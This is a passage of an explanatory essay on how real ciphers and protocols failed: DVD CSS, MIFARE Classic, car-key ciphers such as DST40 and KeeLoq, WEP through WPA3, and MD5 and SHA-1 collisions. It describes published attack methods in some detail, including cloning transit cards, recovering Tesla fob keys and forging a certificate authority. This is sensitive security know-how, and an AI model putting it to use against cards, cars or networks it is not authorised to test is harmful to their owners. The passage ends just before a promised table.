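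Schneier argued in *DVD Encryption Broken* (1999) that even a much stronger cipher, such as triple-DES, would not have protected DVDs from copying. The industry wants to stop owners from copying their DVDs, but the discs have to play offline, so the owner's player must contain everything needed to decrypt them. A software player also puts the keys and the decrypted film in the memory of a computer that the owner controls.

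A stronger DVD cipher would have kept one leaked player key from exposing the others, and tamper-resistant hardware would have made the first key harder to extract. But only one person had to break the protection, because everyone else could then download that person's program or the decrypted film.

### Reading the MIFARE Classic cipher from a chip

The MIFARE Classic is a contactless card made by NXP for transit fares and door locks. *Dismantling MIFARE Classic* (Garcia, de Koning Gans and colleagues, 2008) cites NXP's estimate that about 200 million were in use, or 85 percent of the contactless smart card market. The card's cipher, Crypto-1, existed only as circuits on a chip of about one square millimeter, and its design stayed secret for 14 years.

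Karsten Nohl, Henryk Plötz and a hacker known as Starbug recovered the Mifare cipher with inexpensive tools and announced their results on 28 December 2007, according to UVA Security Research Group's *Mifare Cipher Exposed* (2008). *Reverse-Engineering a Cryptographic RFID Tag*, by Nohl, Evans and colleagues, describes the method. The researchers dissolved the plastic card in acetone, polished through the chip's six layers with very fine sandpaper, and photographed the layers through an ordinary microscope. They then joined the photographs with free panorama software.

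The chip contains several thousand logic gates, small circuits that each compute a simple function such as XOR, but only about 70 kinds of them. The researchers marked examples of each kind, and a program found the others in under ten minutes. They then looked for the parts that a stream cipher with a 48-bit key would need, a 48-bit register and a number of XOR gates, and found them in one corner, so they didn't have to reconstruct the whole chip. A nearby circuit had an output but no input and looked like a random number generator. They traced the wires mostly by hand, then studied messages between cards and readers to learn how the key entered the register.

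Crypto-1 is a single 48-bit shift register with a fixed function that computes each keystream bit from 20 of the register's bits. The researchers estimated that 64 reprogrammable chips could try all 2^48 keys in under 50 minutes, about the same rate as EFF's DES machine. Nohl (2008) priced such equipment at $100,000, a high cost for an attacker who only wants free bus rides.

The card's random numbers made an easier attack possible. They came from a 16-bit shift register that started in the same state whenever the card powered up, and the sequence repeated every 0.6 seconds. By controlling the timing, the researchers got a card to produce the same number every time, and they could do the same with a reader's chip. An attacker can therefore compute the responses for nearly all keys in advance and store them in chains, as with A5/1. The chip mixes the key with the card's serial number in such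 a simple way that tables made for one card work for all of them. With these tables, looking up a key takes minutes.

### Cloning the cards

Garcia and colleagues at Radboud University in the Netherlands recovered the whole cipher without opening a chip. They built a device for about €40 that could impersonate any card. They used it to set the contents of a reader's register, changed one bit at a time, and watched whether the first bit of the reply changed. They guessed much of the remaining structure from Hitag2, an NXP cipher for car keys whose design was already online.

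Their fastest attack works because the 20 bits that determine each keystream bit are all in odd-numbered positions of the register. When the register shifts one place, the bits in even positions move into odd ones, so consecutive keystream bits depend on separate halves of the register.

An attacker first lists the roughly half a million (2^19) combinations of 20 bits in one half of the register that produce the correct first keystream bit. After two steps, a new bit enters that half and doubles the list, but checking the entries against the third keystream bit removes about half of them. The list therefore stays about the same size as the attacker uses more of the keystream. The attacker makes a second list for the other half in the same way, then sorts both lists and uses the register's feedback rule to find the entries that fit together. This takes less than a second and about 8 megabytes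 of memory.

An attacker needs no valid card, only one or two attempts to authenticate to a real reader, such as the one on an office door. An attacker who eavesdrops on a card and a reader can recover their keys, clone the card, or restore it to an earlier state, such as before its owner spent the credit. The Radboud group carried out the attacks on London's Oyster card and the Dutch OV-Chipkaart. Transit companies had central systems that looked for suspicious journeys, so a cloned card might not have worked for long.

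Companies that installed MIFARE systems maintained that nobody could carry out these attacks unnoticed. Garcia, van Rossum and colleagues responded with four attacks that needed only wireless access to a card. NXP had asked a Dutch court to stop the Radboud group from publishing its work on the cipher. The court refused, and the group published its paper in 2008.

### Newer cards and a back door

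In 2020 the Chinese company Shanghai Fudan Microelectronics released a MIFARE-compatible chip designed to resist all the known attacks that need only a card. In *MIFARE Classic*, Teuwen (2024) describes finding a back door in the chip by trying unexpected commands. The card accepted one such command with a secret key that was the same on every chip of that model. Anyone who knows this key can hold a reader near a card for a few minutes and recover all the keys its owner has set.

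A second key opened Fudan's previous model and even some old cards from NXP and Infineon. The discovery doesn't show who put the back door there or why. Quarkslab (2024), the security company where Teuwen worked, reports finding Fudan cards in hotels in the United States, Europe and India. It suspects that many customers don't know who made the chips they bought.

Some newer MIFARE cards use published ciphers, but attackers can still exploit weaknesses in their protocols. *BREAKMEIFYOUCAN!* (Nye, Teuwen and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks on the MIFARE Ultralight C, which uses triple-DES with a 112-bit key. An attacker who relays messages between a card and a reader and overwrites parts of the key can, in some installations, reduce the number of possible keys from 2^112 to 2^28 or fewer. A computer testing a billion keys a second could try 2^28 keys in about a quarter of a second.

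### Car keys

Many car keys contain a chip that must answer an encrypted challenge before the engine will start. In 1995, Texas Instruments introduced a family of these chips that used a 40-bit key and a secret cipher, now known as DST40. In *Security Analysis of a Cryptographically-Enabled RFID Device*, Bono, Green and colleagues (2005) worked out the cipher from a rough published diagram and the chip's answers to chosen challenges. They then built a machine from 16 reprogrammable chips that found a key in under an hour. With simulated chips, they started a 2005 Ford and bought gasoline through ExxonMobil's Speedpass system.

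The Tesla Model S key fob later used the same cipher. In *Fast, Furious and Insecure*, Wouters, Marin and colleagues report that they had expected an 80-bit successor. The fob answers each 40-bit challenge with a 24-bit response and doesn't check whether the challenge came from the car. The researchers could therefore pick one challenge in advance, compute the response for every possible key, and sort the keys by response into 2^24 files of about 65,000 keys each, which filled 5.4 terabytes.

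A thief who stands about a meter from the owner can send the fob this challenge and use the response to pick the right file. The thief then sends a second challenge and tests keys from the file against the response. Finding the correct key takes about 33,000 trials on average, which took less than two seconds on a small computer. That one key both unlocked and started the car. The equipment cost about $600 and fit in a backpack.

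KeeLoq, a cipher for garage doors and car remotes, has a longer key. *Attacks on the KeeLoq Block Cipher and Authentication Systems* (Bogdanov, 2007) describes an attack that takes 2^37 encryptions instead of 2^64. But the attack needs the encryptions of all 2^32 possible blocks, far more than anyone could easily collect from a remote.

In *On the Power of Power Analysis in the Real World*, Eisenbarth, Kasper and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring how much power KeeLoq chips use. A chip draws slightly more or less power depending on the bits it is processing. The attacker guesses a few bits of the key, predicts how the power should vary from message to message, and keeps the guess that best fits the measurements. The attacker then moves on to the next few bits.

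Ten measurements were enough to clone a remote. The same method worked on receivers, which contain a manufacturer's key used to derive the keys of individual remotes. An announcement quoted in Schneier's *KeeLoq Still Broken* (2008) says recovering the manufacturer's key took less than a day. Anyone who has this key can clone a remote after intercepting two messages. Like DVD player keys, the manufacturer's key was a shared secret inside equipment that customers could take apart. It is less clear which cars were affected, and Eisenbarth and Kasper put a question mark beside their list of carmakers said to use KeeLoq.

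| Cipher | Key length | Cost of a practical attack | Known period of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| DST40 | 40 bits | Under an hour on 16 chips in 2005; seconds with a $600 kit in 2018 | 1995 to at least 2018 |
| KeeLoq | 64 bits | Ten power measurements for a remote; under a day for the manufacturer's key | In wide use by 2008 |
| Hitag2 | 48 bits | Under six minutes in 2012 | By 2005 to at least 2019 |

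Some carmakers also managed their cryptographic keys badly. Wouters and colleagues cite a 2016 study of remote entry systems that the Volkswagen Group used between 1995 and 2016. Some of these systems relied on a single master key, so an attacker who extracted it could clone a remote after intercepting one transmission.

### The Megamos injunction

Another widely used car-key cipher, Megamos Crypto, led to a longer legal fight. In 2013 a team led by Roel Verdult, who had also worked on the MIFARE attacks, extracted the cipher from the software of a device that programs new car keys. They found practical attacks on both the cipher and its protocol. Volkswagen obtained an injunction from the High Court in England, and the team's paper didn't appear until 2015.

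The injunction may have kept a ready-made method from some thieves, but the programming software was still in circulation, and a skilled criminal could have analyzed it just as the researchers had. The injunction also gave carmakers two more years to replace vulnerable keys, though that is a short time for the car industry. Bono and colleagues had warned in 2005 that replacing existing keys would be expensive and that a new cipher might take years to reach a given model.

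### Did the chips have to be so weak?

Manufacturers faced limits on cost and power. The chips in transit cards and many car keys have no battery and draw power from the reader's radio signal. Crypto-1 took up about 400 gates, while the smallest known version of AES for such chips needed 3,400 and took 10 milliseconds to encrypt a block. A MIFARE Classic chip cost about €0.50, and chips with stronger ciphers cost at least twice as much. A transit agency buying millions of cards to protect small fares could reasonably choose the cheaper chip.

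These limits don't explain all the flaws, though. Nohl and colleagues calculated that the same chip area could have held a 64-bit cipher if the cipher had also generated the random numbers, replacing the separate generator. Resetting that generator at every start took extra circuitry and made the numbers more predictable. A published cipher called TEA would have needed about twice the area of Crypto-1 and taken ten times as long to authenticate a card, but at roughly 10 milliseconds that was still fast enough for most uses. The researchers left open whether any cipher with fewer than 500 gates could be secure.

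Cost is a much weaker excuse for a luxury car. The Tesla fob had its own microcontroller, and Texas Instruments sold similar products with AES. A better cipher wouldn't have prevented every theft, since thieves can relay messages between a car and a fob in the owner's house without breaking any encryption. Wouters, Gierlichs and Preneel (2021), in *My other car is your car*, also compromised the Tesla Model X, even though it used secure ciphers.

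### What secrecy bought

CSS stayed secret for about three years, DST40 for ten and Crypto-1 for 14. Once outsiders had the designs, they broke the ciphers quickly. Stevenson needed only days to break CSS, and an attack on Crypto-1 that took under a second followed less than a year after the first announcement about that cipher. An outside reviewer would probably have noticed CSS's 17-bit register or the MIFARE card's 16-bit random numbers before either product went on sale.

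Nohl argued that obscurity adds security only in the short run and that the lack of peer review does harm later. But Crypto-1 lasted 14 years, a long time for a cheap card, and NXP may have benefited overall. Late customers did worse, including the Dutch government, which was planning to use the card in a national ticketing system when the Crypto-1 results came out and had to reconsider.

Secrecy may also not have kept out the people best placed to exploit the ciphers. Teuwen points to a 2001 Fudan patent application that appears to describe the MIFARE protocol, about six years before any researcher publicly recovered it. If so, a competitor knew how the card worked while the transit agencies buying it could not get an independent opinion.

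In 2005 Bono and colleagues voluntarily withheld details of the DST40 cipher to give the industry time to replace it, but Tesla's key fobs still used it 13 years later. Tesla's supplier, Pektron, had built the system, and Texas Instruments required a nondisclosure agreement for the chip's full datasheet. Wouters and colleagues argue that such secrecy makes it harder for carmakers to check what they are buying.

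## How did WEP fail, and did its successors do better?

Wired Equivalent Privacy (WEP), the first Wi-Fi encryption, came with the original Wi-Fi standard in 1997. It used RC4, a stream cipher that cryptographers knew well and trusted. WEP still failed within four years, mainly because of how its designers used RC4. Researchers have also found flaws in all three of its replacements, WPA, WPA2 and WPA3.

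### How WEP encrypted a packet

Everyone on a WEP network normally shared one secret key of 40 bits, or 104 bits in an extended version that manufacturers sold as "128-bit." To send a packet, a device attached a 32-bit checksum to the message and picked a 24-bit nonce. It put the nonce in front of the secret key, used the combination as the RC4 key, and XORed the resulting keystream with the message and checksum. The device sent the nonce unencrypted so the receiver could produce the same keystream.

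WEP has only 2^24 nonces, about 16.8 million. If devices choose them at random, a repeat is more likely than not after about 4,800 packets, by the birthday estimate. *Intercepting Mobile Communications*, by Borisov, Goldberg and Wagner, considers a busy access point, the radio that links wireless devices to the wired network, sending 1,500-byte packets at five million bits a second. That is about 417 packets a second, so random nonces would probably repeat within 12 seconds. Counting through the nonces would use them up in about 11 hours. Some cards restarted the count at 0 whenever the user plugged them in, and the standard didn't require a new nonce for each packet.

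When two packets share a nonce, an attacker who knows the text of one can read the other. The attacker could supply that text by emailing someone on the network. An attacker could eventually store the keystream for every nonce in about 25 gigabytes and decrypt everything, however long the secret key was.

### Changing a message without the key

WEP's checksum, CRC-32, detects radio errors. It offers no protection against deliberate changes, because the checksum of two messages XORed together equals the XOR of their checksums. Suppose a toy checksum for four-bit messages is the XOR of the first two bits with the last two. An attacker who wants to flip the first bit of an encrypted message can work out the checksum of 1000, which is 10, and XOR both into the ciphertext:

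| | Message | Checksum |
|---|---|---|
| Original text | 1001 | 11 |
| Keystream | 0101 | 10 |
| Ciphertext | 1100 | 01 |
| Attacker's change | 1000 | 10 |
| Altered ciphertext | 0100 | 11 |
| Receiver's decryption | 0001 | 01 |

The checksum of 0001 is 01, so the receiver accepts the altered message. The attacker needed neither the key nor the original text.

Borisov and colleagues used this to make the access point decrypt messages for the attacker. Each packet carries its destination's internet address, which an attacker can often guess. The attacker changes it to the address of a computer they control, and the access point decrypts the packet and forwards it there.

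The login procedure was even weaker. The access point sent a random challenge unencrypted, and the device returned it encrypted. An eavesdropper could XOR the two to get the keystream, then use it to answer any later challenge, because access points accepted reused nonces.

### The nonces that leaked the key

In August 2001 a worse problem became known, this time in RC4 itself. RC4 starts with a list of the numbers 0 to 255 in order, at positions 0 to 255, and uses the key to shuffle them. A pointer starts at 0. For each position in turn, RC4 adds the number at that position and the next key byte to the pointer, then swaps the number at that position with the number at the pointer. Sums wrap around at 256, and the key repeats when it runs out.

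Fluhrer, Mantin and Shamir (2001) found that for some keys, a few key bytes have too much influence on the first output. In WEP, the first three key bytes are the nonce, which everyone can see. Suppose the nonce is 3, 255, 10 and the first secret byte is 42:

| Position | Key byte | New pointer | After the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 0 + 0 + 3 = 3 | Position 0 holds 3, position 3 holds 0 |
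| 1 | 255 | 3 + 1 + 255 = 259, or 3 | Position 1 holds 0, position 3 holds 1 |
| 2 | 10 | 3 + 2 + 10 = 15 | Position 2 holds 15, position 15 holds 2 |
| 3 | 42 | 15 + 1 + 42 = 58 | Position 3 holds 58, position 58 holds 1 |

To produce its first output byte, RC4 looks up the number at position 1, here 0, and swaps the numbers at positions 1 and 0. It adds those two numbers, 0 and 3, and outputs the number at position 3, which is 58. The attacker can compute the first three rows from the nonce, so they know the output should be 16 plus the secret byte. Subtracting 16 from 58 gives the secret byte, 42.

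This works only if the other 252 swaps leave positions 0, 1 and 3 alone, which happens about 5 percent of the time. The attacker therefore collects many nonces that begin with 3, 255 and keeps the most common answer. Nonces that begin with 4, 255 then reveal the second secret byte, and so on. The first byte of nearly every Wi-Fi packet is a fixed header value, so the attacker can get the first byte of keystream.

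One random nonce in 65,536 begins with a given pair of bytes, so five million packets should include about 76 useful nonces for each key byte. Those nonces should yield the correct value of the byte about four times and any particular wrong value less than once. The Register (2007) reports that the 2001 attack needed more than five million packets, which fits this estimate.

Within weeks, Stubblefield, Ioannidis and Rubin (2001) reported in *Using the Fluhrer, Mantin, and Shamir Attack to Break WEP* that, with the administrator's permission, they had recovered the "128-bit" key of a working network just by listening to its traffic. Kargl's *Wireless (In-)Security* also lists two public cracking tools, WEPCrack and AirSnort, under August 2001.

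Later attacks needed far fewer packets. Tews, Weinmann and Pyshkin (2007), in *Breaking 104 bit WEP in less than 60 seconds*, used a statistical bias that occurs with any nonce, so every packet gave a slightly better than random guess at the key. Instead of waiting for traffic, they recorded one encrypted request and resent it repeatedly, and the network answered each copy with a new nonce. The computation took about 2^20 RC4 key setups, which is negligible on a laptop. *Smashing WEP in A Passive Attack* later further reduced the number of packets needed.

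| Attack | Packets needed |
|---|---|
| Fluhrer and colleagues, 2001 | More than 5 million |
| KoreK, an anonymous hacker, 2004 | Hundreds of thousands |
| Tews and colleagues, 2007 | Under 40,000 for a 50 percent chance, 85,000 for 95 percent |
| *Smashing WEP in A Passive Attack* | 22,500 for a 50 percent chance |

The last two rows are for 104-bit keys. *Breaking WEP in less than 60 Seconds* (Tews, 2007) reports that WEP was still the most widely used Wi-Fi protection in 2007.

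### What misled the committee

WEP's designers wanted only to protect users from casual eavesdropping, about as well as a cable would. They assumed an attacker would have to find the key by brute force, so key length seemed to be what mattered most. US export rules had set it at 40 bits. Those rules explain little of WEP's failure, because every attack described above still worked after manufacturers extended the key to 104 bits, too long for any brute-force search.

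RC4's good reputation was misleading. RC4 has no separate input for a nonce, so WEP's designers had to invent a way to add one, and nobody had tested their method. Hashing the nonce and key together, or discarding the first few hundred bytes of keystream, would have stopped the 2001 attack.

The designers also followed habits that work well in networking. Network engineers prefer devices that accept anything a neighbor might reasonably send and remember as little as possible about past messages. WEP receivers therefore had to accept repeated nonces, which another manufacturer's device might legitimately send.

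Borisov and colleagues argue that public review would almost certainly have caught many of WEP's flaws. They are probably right about the checksum and the short nonce. Cryptographers had published warnings about such checksums since the 1980s. The designers knew that repeating a keystream was dangerous, and a reviewer needed only the birthday estimate to see how soon nonces would repeat. The leaking nonces would have been harder to spot. The standard was public, but a copy cost hundreds of dollars and the committee didn't seek out cryptographers. Two sets of researchers warned about WEP's nonces in 2000, when manufacturers had already built WEP into their products.

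### WPA, a repair for old hardware

Many existing Wi-Fi cards couldn't run a stronger cipher such as AES, so WPA, released in 2003, kept RC4 to let owners upgrade with new software. *False Sense of Security on Protected Wi-Fi Networks* (2025) describes WPA's main change, TKIP, which generates a new 128-bit key for each packet. TKIP mixes the secret key with a 48-bit packet counter, and receivers reject old counter values. It also adds a keyed check called Michael, which had to be simple enough to run on the old chips. To make up for Michael's weakness, a network shuts down for a minute after two failed checks within a minute.

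WPA also kept WEP's checksum, and in 2008 two German researchers used it to decrypt short packets. The attacker cuts the last byte off an encrypted packet, guesses its value, and corrects the checksum to match the guess. If the guess is wrong, the checksum fails and the device silently drops the packet. If it is right, the checksum passes but Michael fails, and the device reports the failure. The attacker learns the byte from this report, much as in a padding oracle attack, then waits a minute to avoid the shutdown before starting on the next byte.

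The attack takes a little over 12 minutes to decrypt a short packet with 12 unknown bytes. It requires a network that keeps separate counters for different kinds of traffic, because the attacker has to resend the packet where its counter value still looks new. The attacker can then forge a few more packets but doesn't learn the network's key.

### WPA2 and what its proofs left out

WPA2 replaced RC4 with AES and the old checksum with a secure keyed one. A device joining a network already shares a master key with the access point, usually derived from the password. The two exchange random numbers in the first two messages of a handshake and use them to compute a new session key. The third message tells the device to install this key, and the fourth confirms it. The device then numbers its packets and uses the numbers as nonces.

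Researchers had proved that WPA2's handshake keeps the session key secret and lets each side verify the other's identity. In *KRACKing WPA2 by Forcing Nonce Reuse*, Vanhoef (2017) recalls that someone asked at his PhD defense in July 2016 whether WPA2 was really secure. It seemed to be, because of the proof and because no attack except password guessing had appeared in over a decade. He later wondered what would happen if the function that installs the key ran twice.

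An attacker can exploit WPA2's four-way handshake by blocking the fourth message. The access point gets no reply, so it sends the third message again. The device then installs the same key a second time and resets its packet numbers, so its next packets reuse the old keystream. The flaw was worse on some Linux and Android devices. They erased the session key from memory after installing it, which is normally good practice, so the second installation loaded a key of all zeros.

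The handshake proof was still correct, because nobody learns the session key in the basic attack, but it didn't cover when a device installs the key. WPA2's encryption method had its own proof, which assumed that nonces never repeat. The mistake was in the step between the handshake and the encryption, which neither proof covered.

Manufacturers could fix the key-reinstallation flaw with software updates, but the first fixes were incomplete. *Release the Kraken* (Vanhoef and Piessens, 2018) showed that attackers could still make devices reinstall the key for group messages by combining the handshake with a message that devices use when waking from sleep. Researchers later built a mathematical model of WPA2 that allowed for repeated nonces. They used it to reproduce the key-reinstallation attacks and prove that some of the proposed countermeasures keep the keys secret.

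### WPA3

WPA2 never protected weak passwords, because an attacker could record one handshake and then test millions of passwords against it offline. WPA3, released in April 2018, uses a handshake called Simultaneous Authentication of Equals (SAE), which is meant to require a new exchange with a live device for every guess.

In 2019 researchers published a group of flaws in WPA3 called Dragonblood. *WiFiPenTester* (2026) lists downgrade attacks, side-channel leaks and denial-of-service attacks among them. The downgrade attack exploited networks that still accepted WPA2 to support older devices. An attacker could imitate such a network, offer only WPA2, and record enough of the handshake to test password guesses offline. The main side-channel leak came from a calculation that turned the password into a number by trial and error. The number of tries depended on the password, so timing the calculation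 could help an attacker rule out guesses offline.

*What a Mesh* (Metere, Lilli and colleagues, 2026) checked the 2020 version of the SAE standard with two kinds of mathematical model and found more than 20 undocumented problems, though not all of them lead to practical attacks. In one attack, the attacker blocks a device's messages and sends them back to it, and the device accepts its own messages as proof that the other side knows the password. Cryptographers knew about this attack by February 2015 and had a simple check to stop it, but the check disappeared when SAE entered the Wi-Fi standard in 2016. Programmers patched their own software in 2019, but the mistake stayed in the main text of the standard.

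The second model showed that a device could get stuck after receiving a faulty message, because the standard didn't specify how to handle the error. An attacker could use this to keep someone off the network. The first model couldn't represent this kind of failure, and the second couldn't detect the reflected messages. Both models also have other limits. Metere and colleagues assume that the cryptographic calculations leak nothing and that attackers can't test passwords offline, so their proofs don't rule out leaks like those found in 2019. They did confirm in their model that the session key stays secret, and the standard now includes most of their corrections.

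### Did each generation fail less badly?

| Generation | First serious published attack | What the attacker gained |
|---|---|---|
| WEP, 1997 | 2000–2001 | The network's key, and so all its traffic |
| WPA, 2003 | 2008 | A few short packets |
| WPA2, 2004 | 2017 | Some traffic from a nearby device |
| WPA3, 2018 | 2019 | Help with guessing the password |

WPA3's first serious flaws appeared after only a year, much sooner than WPA2's, but more researchers were studying Wi-Fi by then. The cryptography clearly improved when judged by what an attacker can do, which is a better measure than how soon flaws appear. Patches removed most of the later flaws, while no small software update could make WEP safe. Only WPA3 seriously addressed the problem of weak passwords, though. A WPA2 network with a weak password could fail as completely as a WEP network, because an attacker who guessed the password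 could join the network and often decrypt other people's traffic.

Attackers can also force devices off older networks by forging unencrypted disconnection messages. WPA3 requires protection for these messages. *A Software-Defined Testbed for Quantifying Deauthentication Resilience in Modern Wi-Fi Networks* (2026) reports that the attack disconnected no WPA3 devices in its tests. The researchers expect that better-equipped attackers could still put WPA3 networks out of service.

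The improvement is smaller outside the encryption itself. In 2021 Vanhoef published flaws in how devices split packets and bundle them together, some of which dated back to the 1997 standard. For example, the flag that tells a receiver to treat a packet as a bundle was unprotected, so an attacker could change it and make the receiver read part of the data as a new packet. *In Numeris Veritas* (2025) mentions flaws in how access points queue packets that can let an attacker bypass WPA3's encryption completely.

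*AirSnitch*, a February 2026 paper by Zhou, Pu and colleagues, reported attacks on client isolation, a feature meant to stop people on the same Wi-Fi network from attacking each other. At least one attack worked on each of the five recent home routers, two open-source router systems and two university networks tested. In one attack, the attacker sends a packet to the network's gateway, which forwards it to the victim even though the access point blocks direct messages. Another attack uses the group-message key, which every device on the network usually has.

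These attacks work under every version of WPA, but the attacker must already be connected to the network, or to another network on the same equipment. Client isolation isn't part of the Wi-Fi standard, so each manufacturer invented its own version. A hotel guest using WPA3 is much safer from someone in the parking lot than a WEP user was, but may still be exposed to the guest in the next room.

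## How were collisions found in MD5 and SHA-1?

MD5 and SHA-1, for years the two most common hash functions, failed even when programmers used them as intended, whereas WEP failed mainly because its designers misused RC4. Rivest published MD5 in 1992 in *The MD5 Message-Digest Algorithm*. He intended it for digital signatures and conjectured that finding a collision, meaning two messages with the same hash value, was infeasible. By the birthday estimate, a brute-force search for a collision takes about 2^64 operations for MD5's 128-bit hash values and 2^80 for the 160-bit values of SHA-1, which became an American standard in 1995.

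### Chained blocks

Both functions pad a message and split it into 512-bit blocks. They keep a running state, which is as long as the hash value and starts at a fixed public number. A compression function combines the state with the first block to make a new state, then combines that with the second block, and so on. The state after the last block is the hash value.

Suppose a toy hash function has a two-digit state that starts at 50. For each block, it multiplies the state by 3, adds the block, and keeps the last two digits. A message with blocks 7 and 20 takes the state from 50 to 57 and then to 91. A message with blocks 10 and 11 takes it to 60 and then also to 91, so the two messages collide. If we add a third block, 35, to both messages, they end at 08. Once two messages reach the same state, they still collide after the same text is added to both. An attacker who finds one collision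 can therefore build many pairs of colliding files from it.

### What a collision does to a signature

A secure website identifies itself with a certificate, a file that links the site's name to its public key. A certification authority (CA), a company that browsers trust, signs the hash of this file. *Where Things Fall Apart* gives the example of a dishonest customer, Alice, who prepares two certificates with the same hash, one for her own site and one for Bank of America. If the CA signs the first, its signature is also valid for the second.

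Alice has to create both files herself. To forge a signature on a file someone else wrote, she would need a second preimage, which is a different file with the same hash. Brute force would take about 2^128 operations for MD5, and the birthday shortcut doesn't apply because she has to match one particular hash.

### The warnings about MD5

In 1993 Bert den Boer and Antoon Bosselaers found collisions in MD5's compression function, with a program that took about four minutes on a PC. They processed the same block from two different starting states. MD5 always starts from the same state, so their result didn't produce two colliding files. In May 1996 Hans Dobbertin came closer by finding two different blocks that collided from the same starting state, though he had to choose that state himself. Visser explained the result to users of the email encryption program PGP in *Collisions in the MD5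 compression function*, and argued that newer versions should replace MD5.

Nobody knew how to turn these results into a real collision until 2004, when Xiaoyun Wang and her colleagues presented one. Their attack used two blocks and worked from any starting state. MD5CRK, a project that had been trying to find a collision by brute force, stopped early.

### How a difference cancels out

Wang's method, like differential cryptanalysis of DES, tracks the difference between two messages. In the toy example, the first blocks are 7 and 10, so the states differ by 3. The next multiplication turns this difference into 9. The second blocks, 20 and 11, differ by 9 in the opposite direction, which cancels the difference between the states.

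A compression function scrambles its input thoroughly, so a difference between two messages can develop in many ways. The attacker plans a path, which is a list of the differences that should appear after each step, and then searches for a pair of messages that follows it.

*The first collision for full SHA-1* (Stevens, Bursztein and colleagues, 2017) describes how this works for SHA-1. The function processes each block in 80 steps, and each step uses one 32-bit word. The first 16 words are the block itself, and SHA-1 computes the other 64 from them. If the attacker changes a bit in one word, well-chosen changes in the next five can cancel its effect. SHA-1 computes the later words using only XOR and rotation, so the attacker knows exactly which of their bits will differ and can plan for those differences.

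The attacker can choose the first 16 words to keep a pair of messages on the path, and has limited influence over about eight more steps. After that, most pairs leave the path by chance and the attacker discards them. One graphics card could produce about 58,100 pairs a second that were still on the path after 33 steps, but only about one in 460 trillion of those would produce a collision. One card would therefore need about 250 years on average to find a collision.

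Canceling the difference over two blocks is easier than canceling it over one. The first pair of blocks leaves a small difference in the state. At the end of each block, SHA-1 adds the old state to the result of the 80 steps. The attacker therefore looks for a second pair of blocks whose steps produce exactly the opposite difference, so that the two differences add to zero.

### The forged certification authority

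Wang's collisions required both files to begin identically. In 2005 researchers made two certificates with the same MD5 hash and different public keys, but both named the same owner. Marc Stevens removed the need for identical beginnings in his 2007 master's thesis with a chosen-prefix collision.

When two files begin differently, their MD5 states differ in about half their bits, with no useful pattern. Stevens's method tries many random endings for each file until the states differ in a way that a few more blocks can remove. By the birthday estimate, this search is feasible because any ending of one file can match any ending of the other.

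In 2008 Sotirov, Stevens and colleagues used this method on a real certificate authority (CA) (*MD5 considered harmful today*). They collected about 30,000 certificates from CAs that Firefox trusted. About 9,000 still used MD5, and the CA RapidSSL had issued 97 percent of those.

The researchers wanted RapidSSL to sign an ordinary website certificate whose hash matched that of a second certificate that would make them a certificate authority (CA). Before they could start computing the collision, they had to know everything in the website certificate that came before the colliding blocks, including the serial number and start time that RapidSSL would assign. They could predict the start time because RapidSSL issued every certificate exactly six seconds after the customer clicked the final button. RapidSSL also numbered certificates in order and sold between 800 and 1,000 from Thursday night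 to Sunday night, so they could estimate the serial number.

On a Thursday the researchers bought a certificate to learn the current serial number, picked a target about 1,000 higher, and computed the collision. Shortly before the chosen time on Sunday, they bought more certificates to push the counter to just below the target, and hoped that no other customer would order one in the last 30 seconds. They succeeded on the fourth weekend. The certificates cost $657 in total.

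More than 200 PlayStation 3 consoles took about 18 hours to find suitable random endings, and a PC then computed the last three blocks in 3 to 10 hours. The states that the researchers published show the difference disappearing:

| After block | Bits that differ, out of 128 |
|---|---|
| 7 | 52 |
| 8, which contains the random endings | 27 |
| 9 | 24 |
| 10 | 12 |
| 11 | 0 |

The colliding blocks look like random data, so the researchers hid them in the website certificate's public key, which also looks random. In the forged certificate, they hid them in a comment field that browsers ignored.

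The forged certificate would have let the researchers impersonate any secure website, including sites whose own certificates didn't use MD5. They dated it to August 2004 so that browsers would treat it as expired. RapidSSL's owner, Verisign, immediately stopped using MD5 for new RapidSSL certificates. Random serial numbers would also have stopped the attack, and many CAs already used them, apparently for other reasons.

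Sotirov and colleagues thought it unlikely that anyone had done this before them. In May 2012, however, investigators found Flame, spyware that had infected computers in the Middle East and spread by posing as a Windows update with a forged signature. Stevens developed a way to detect a collision attack from only one of the two colliding files. He used it to prove that the forgers had used an unpublished chosen-prefix attack on MD5, which they had evidently developed themselves. Researchers have linked Flame to governments.

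### SHA-1

In 2005 Wang's team described a collision attack on SHA-1 that would take 2^69 operations, about 2,000 times fewer than brute force. Nobody could afford the computing time, so the break was theoretical. In 2007 researchers in Graz, Austria, estimated that they could find a collision in under 2^61 operations and asked volunteers to lend their computers. After a year and a half, the project had covered less than 10 percent of the search. In 2013 Stevens published an attack that he estimated would take 2^61 operations.

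In October 2015 Stevens and two colleagues found a collision in SHA-1's compression function, using a starting state they could choose. This was a warning similar to Dobbertin's about MD5 in 1996. Jovanovic (2015) pointed out in *Collisions w/SHA-1 ~$100,000 TODAY* that nobody in 1996 knew how to extend Dobbertin's result to a full MD5 collision, which took another eight years, but that the method for SHA-1 was already known.

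In February 2017, Stevens and colleagues, working with Google, produced a full collision, two PDF files that had the same SHA-1 hash but showed different pictures. The work was equivalent to about 2^63.1 SHA-1 computations and took some 6,500 years of processor time and 100 years of graphics-card time. They estimated that renting the graphics cards would have cost $560,000 at Amazon's normal prices, or $110,000 for an attacker who waited for spare capacity. These figures leave out the cheaper first phase, which ran on ordinary processors. The researchers were also lucky, since the second phase would take about two and a half times as long on average.

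*SHA-1 is a Shambles*, by Leurent and Peyrin, announced a chosen-prefix collision for SHA-1 in January 2020. The computation took two months on 900 gaming graphics cards and cost $75,000, though they estimated that repeating it would cost $45,000. Stevens estimated in 2013 that such an attack would take 2^77.1 operations, and a later design, which nobody had carried out, lowered that to 2^67.1. Leurent and Peyrin lowered it to 2^63.4, about 13 times fewer.

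Leurent and Peyrin demonstrated the attack on PGP, whose users sign each other's keys to vouch for their identity. They made one key with the attacker's name and picture and another with the victim's name. Anyone who signed the first key with SHA-1 also unknowingly vouched for the second, which let the attacker sign documents in the victim's name.

### How good were the forecasts?

Jesse Walker of Intel made the best-known forecast of the cost of a SHA-1 collision, though it is often attributed to Schneier (2012), who reprinted it in *When Will We See Collisions for SHA-1?* Walker multiplied the number of operations by the processor time for each, and assumed that the price of computing would halve every 18 months. He estimated that a collision would cost $2.77 million in 2012, $700,000 in 2015, $173,000 in 2018 and $43,000 in 2021. He concluded that organized criminals could afford one by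 2018, and a university project could by 2021.

The table compares his forecast with later figures. The forecasts for 2017 and 2020 come from applying his 18-month rule to the 2015 figure.
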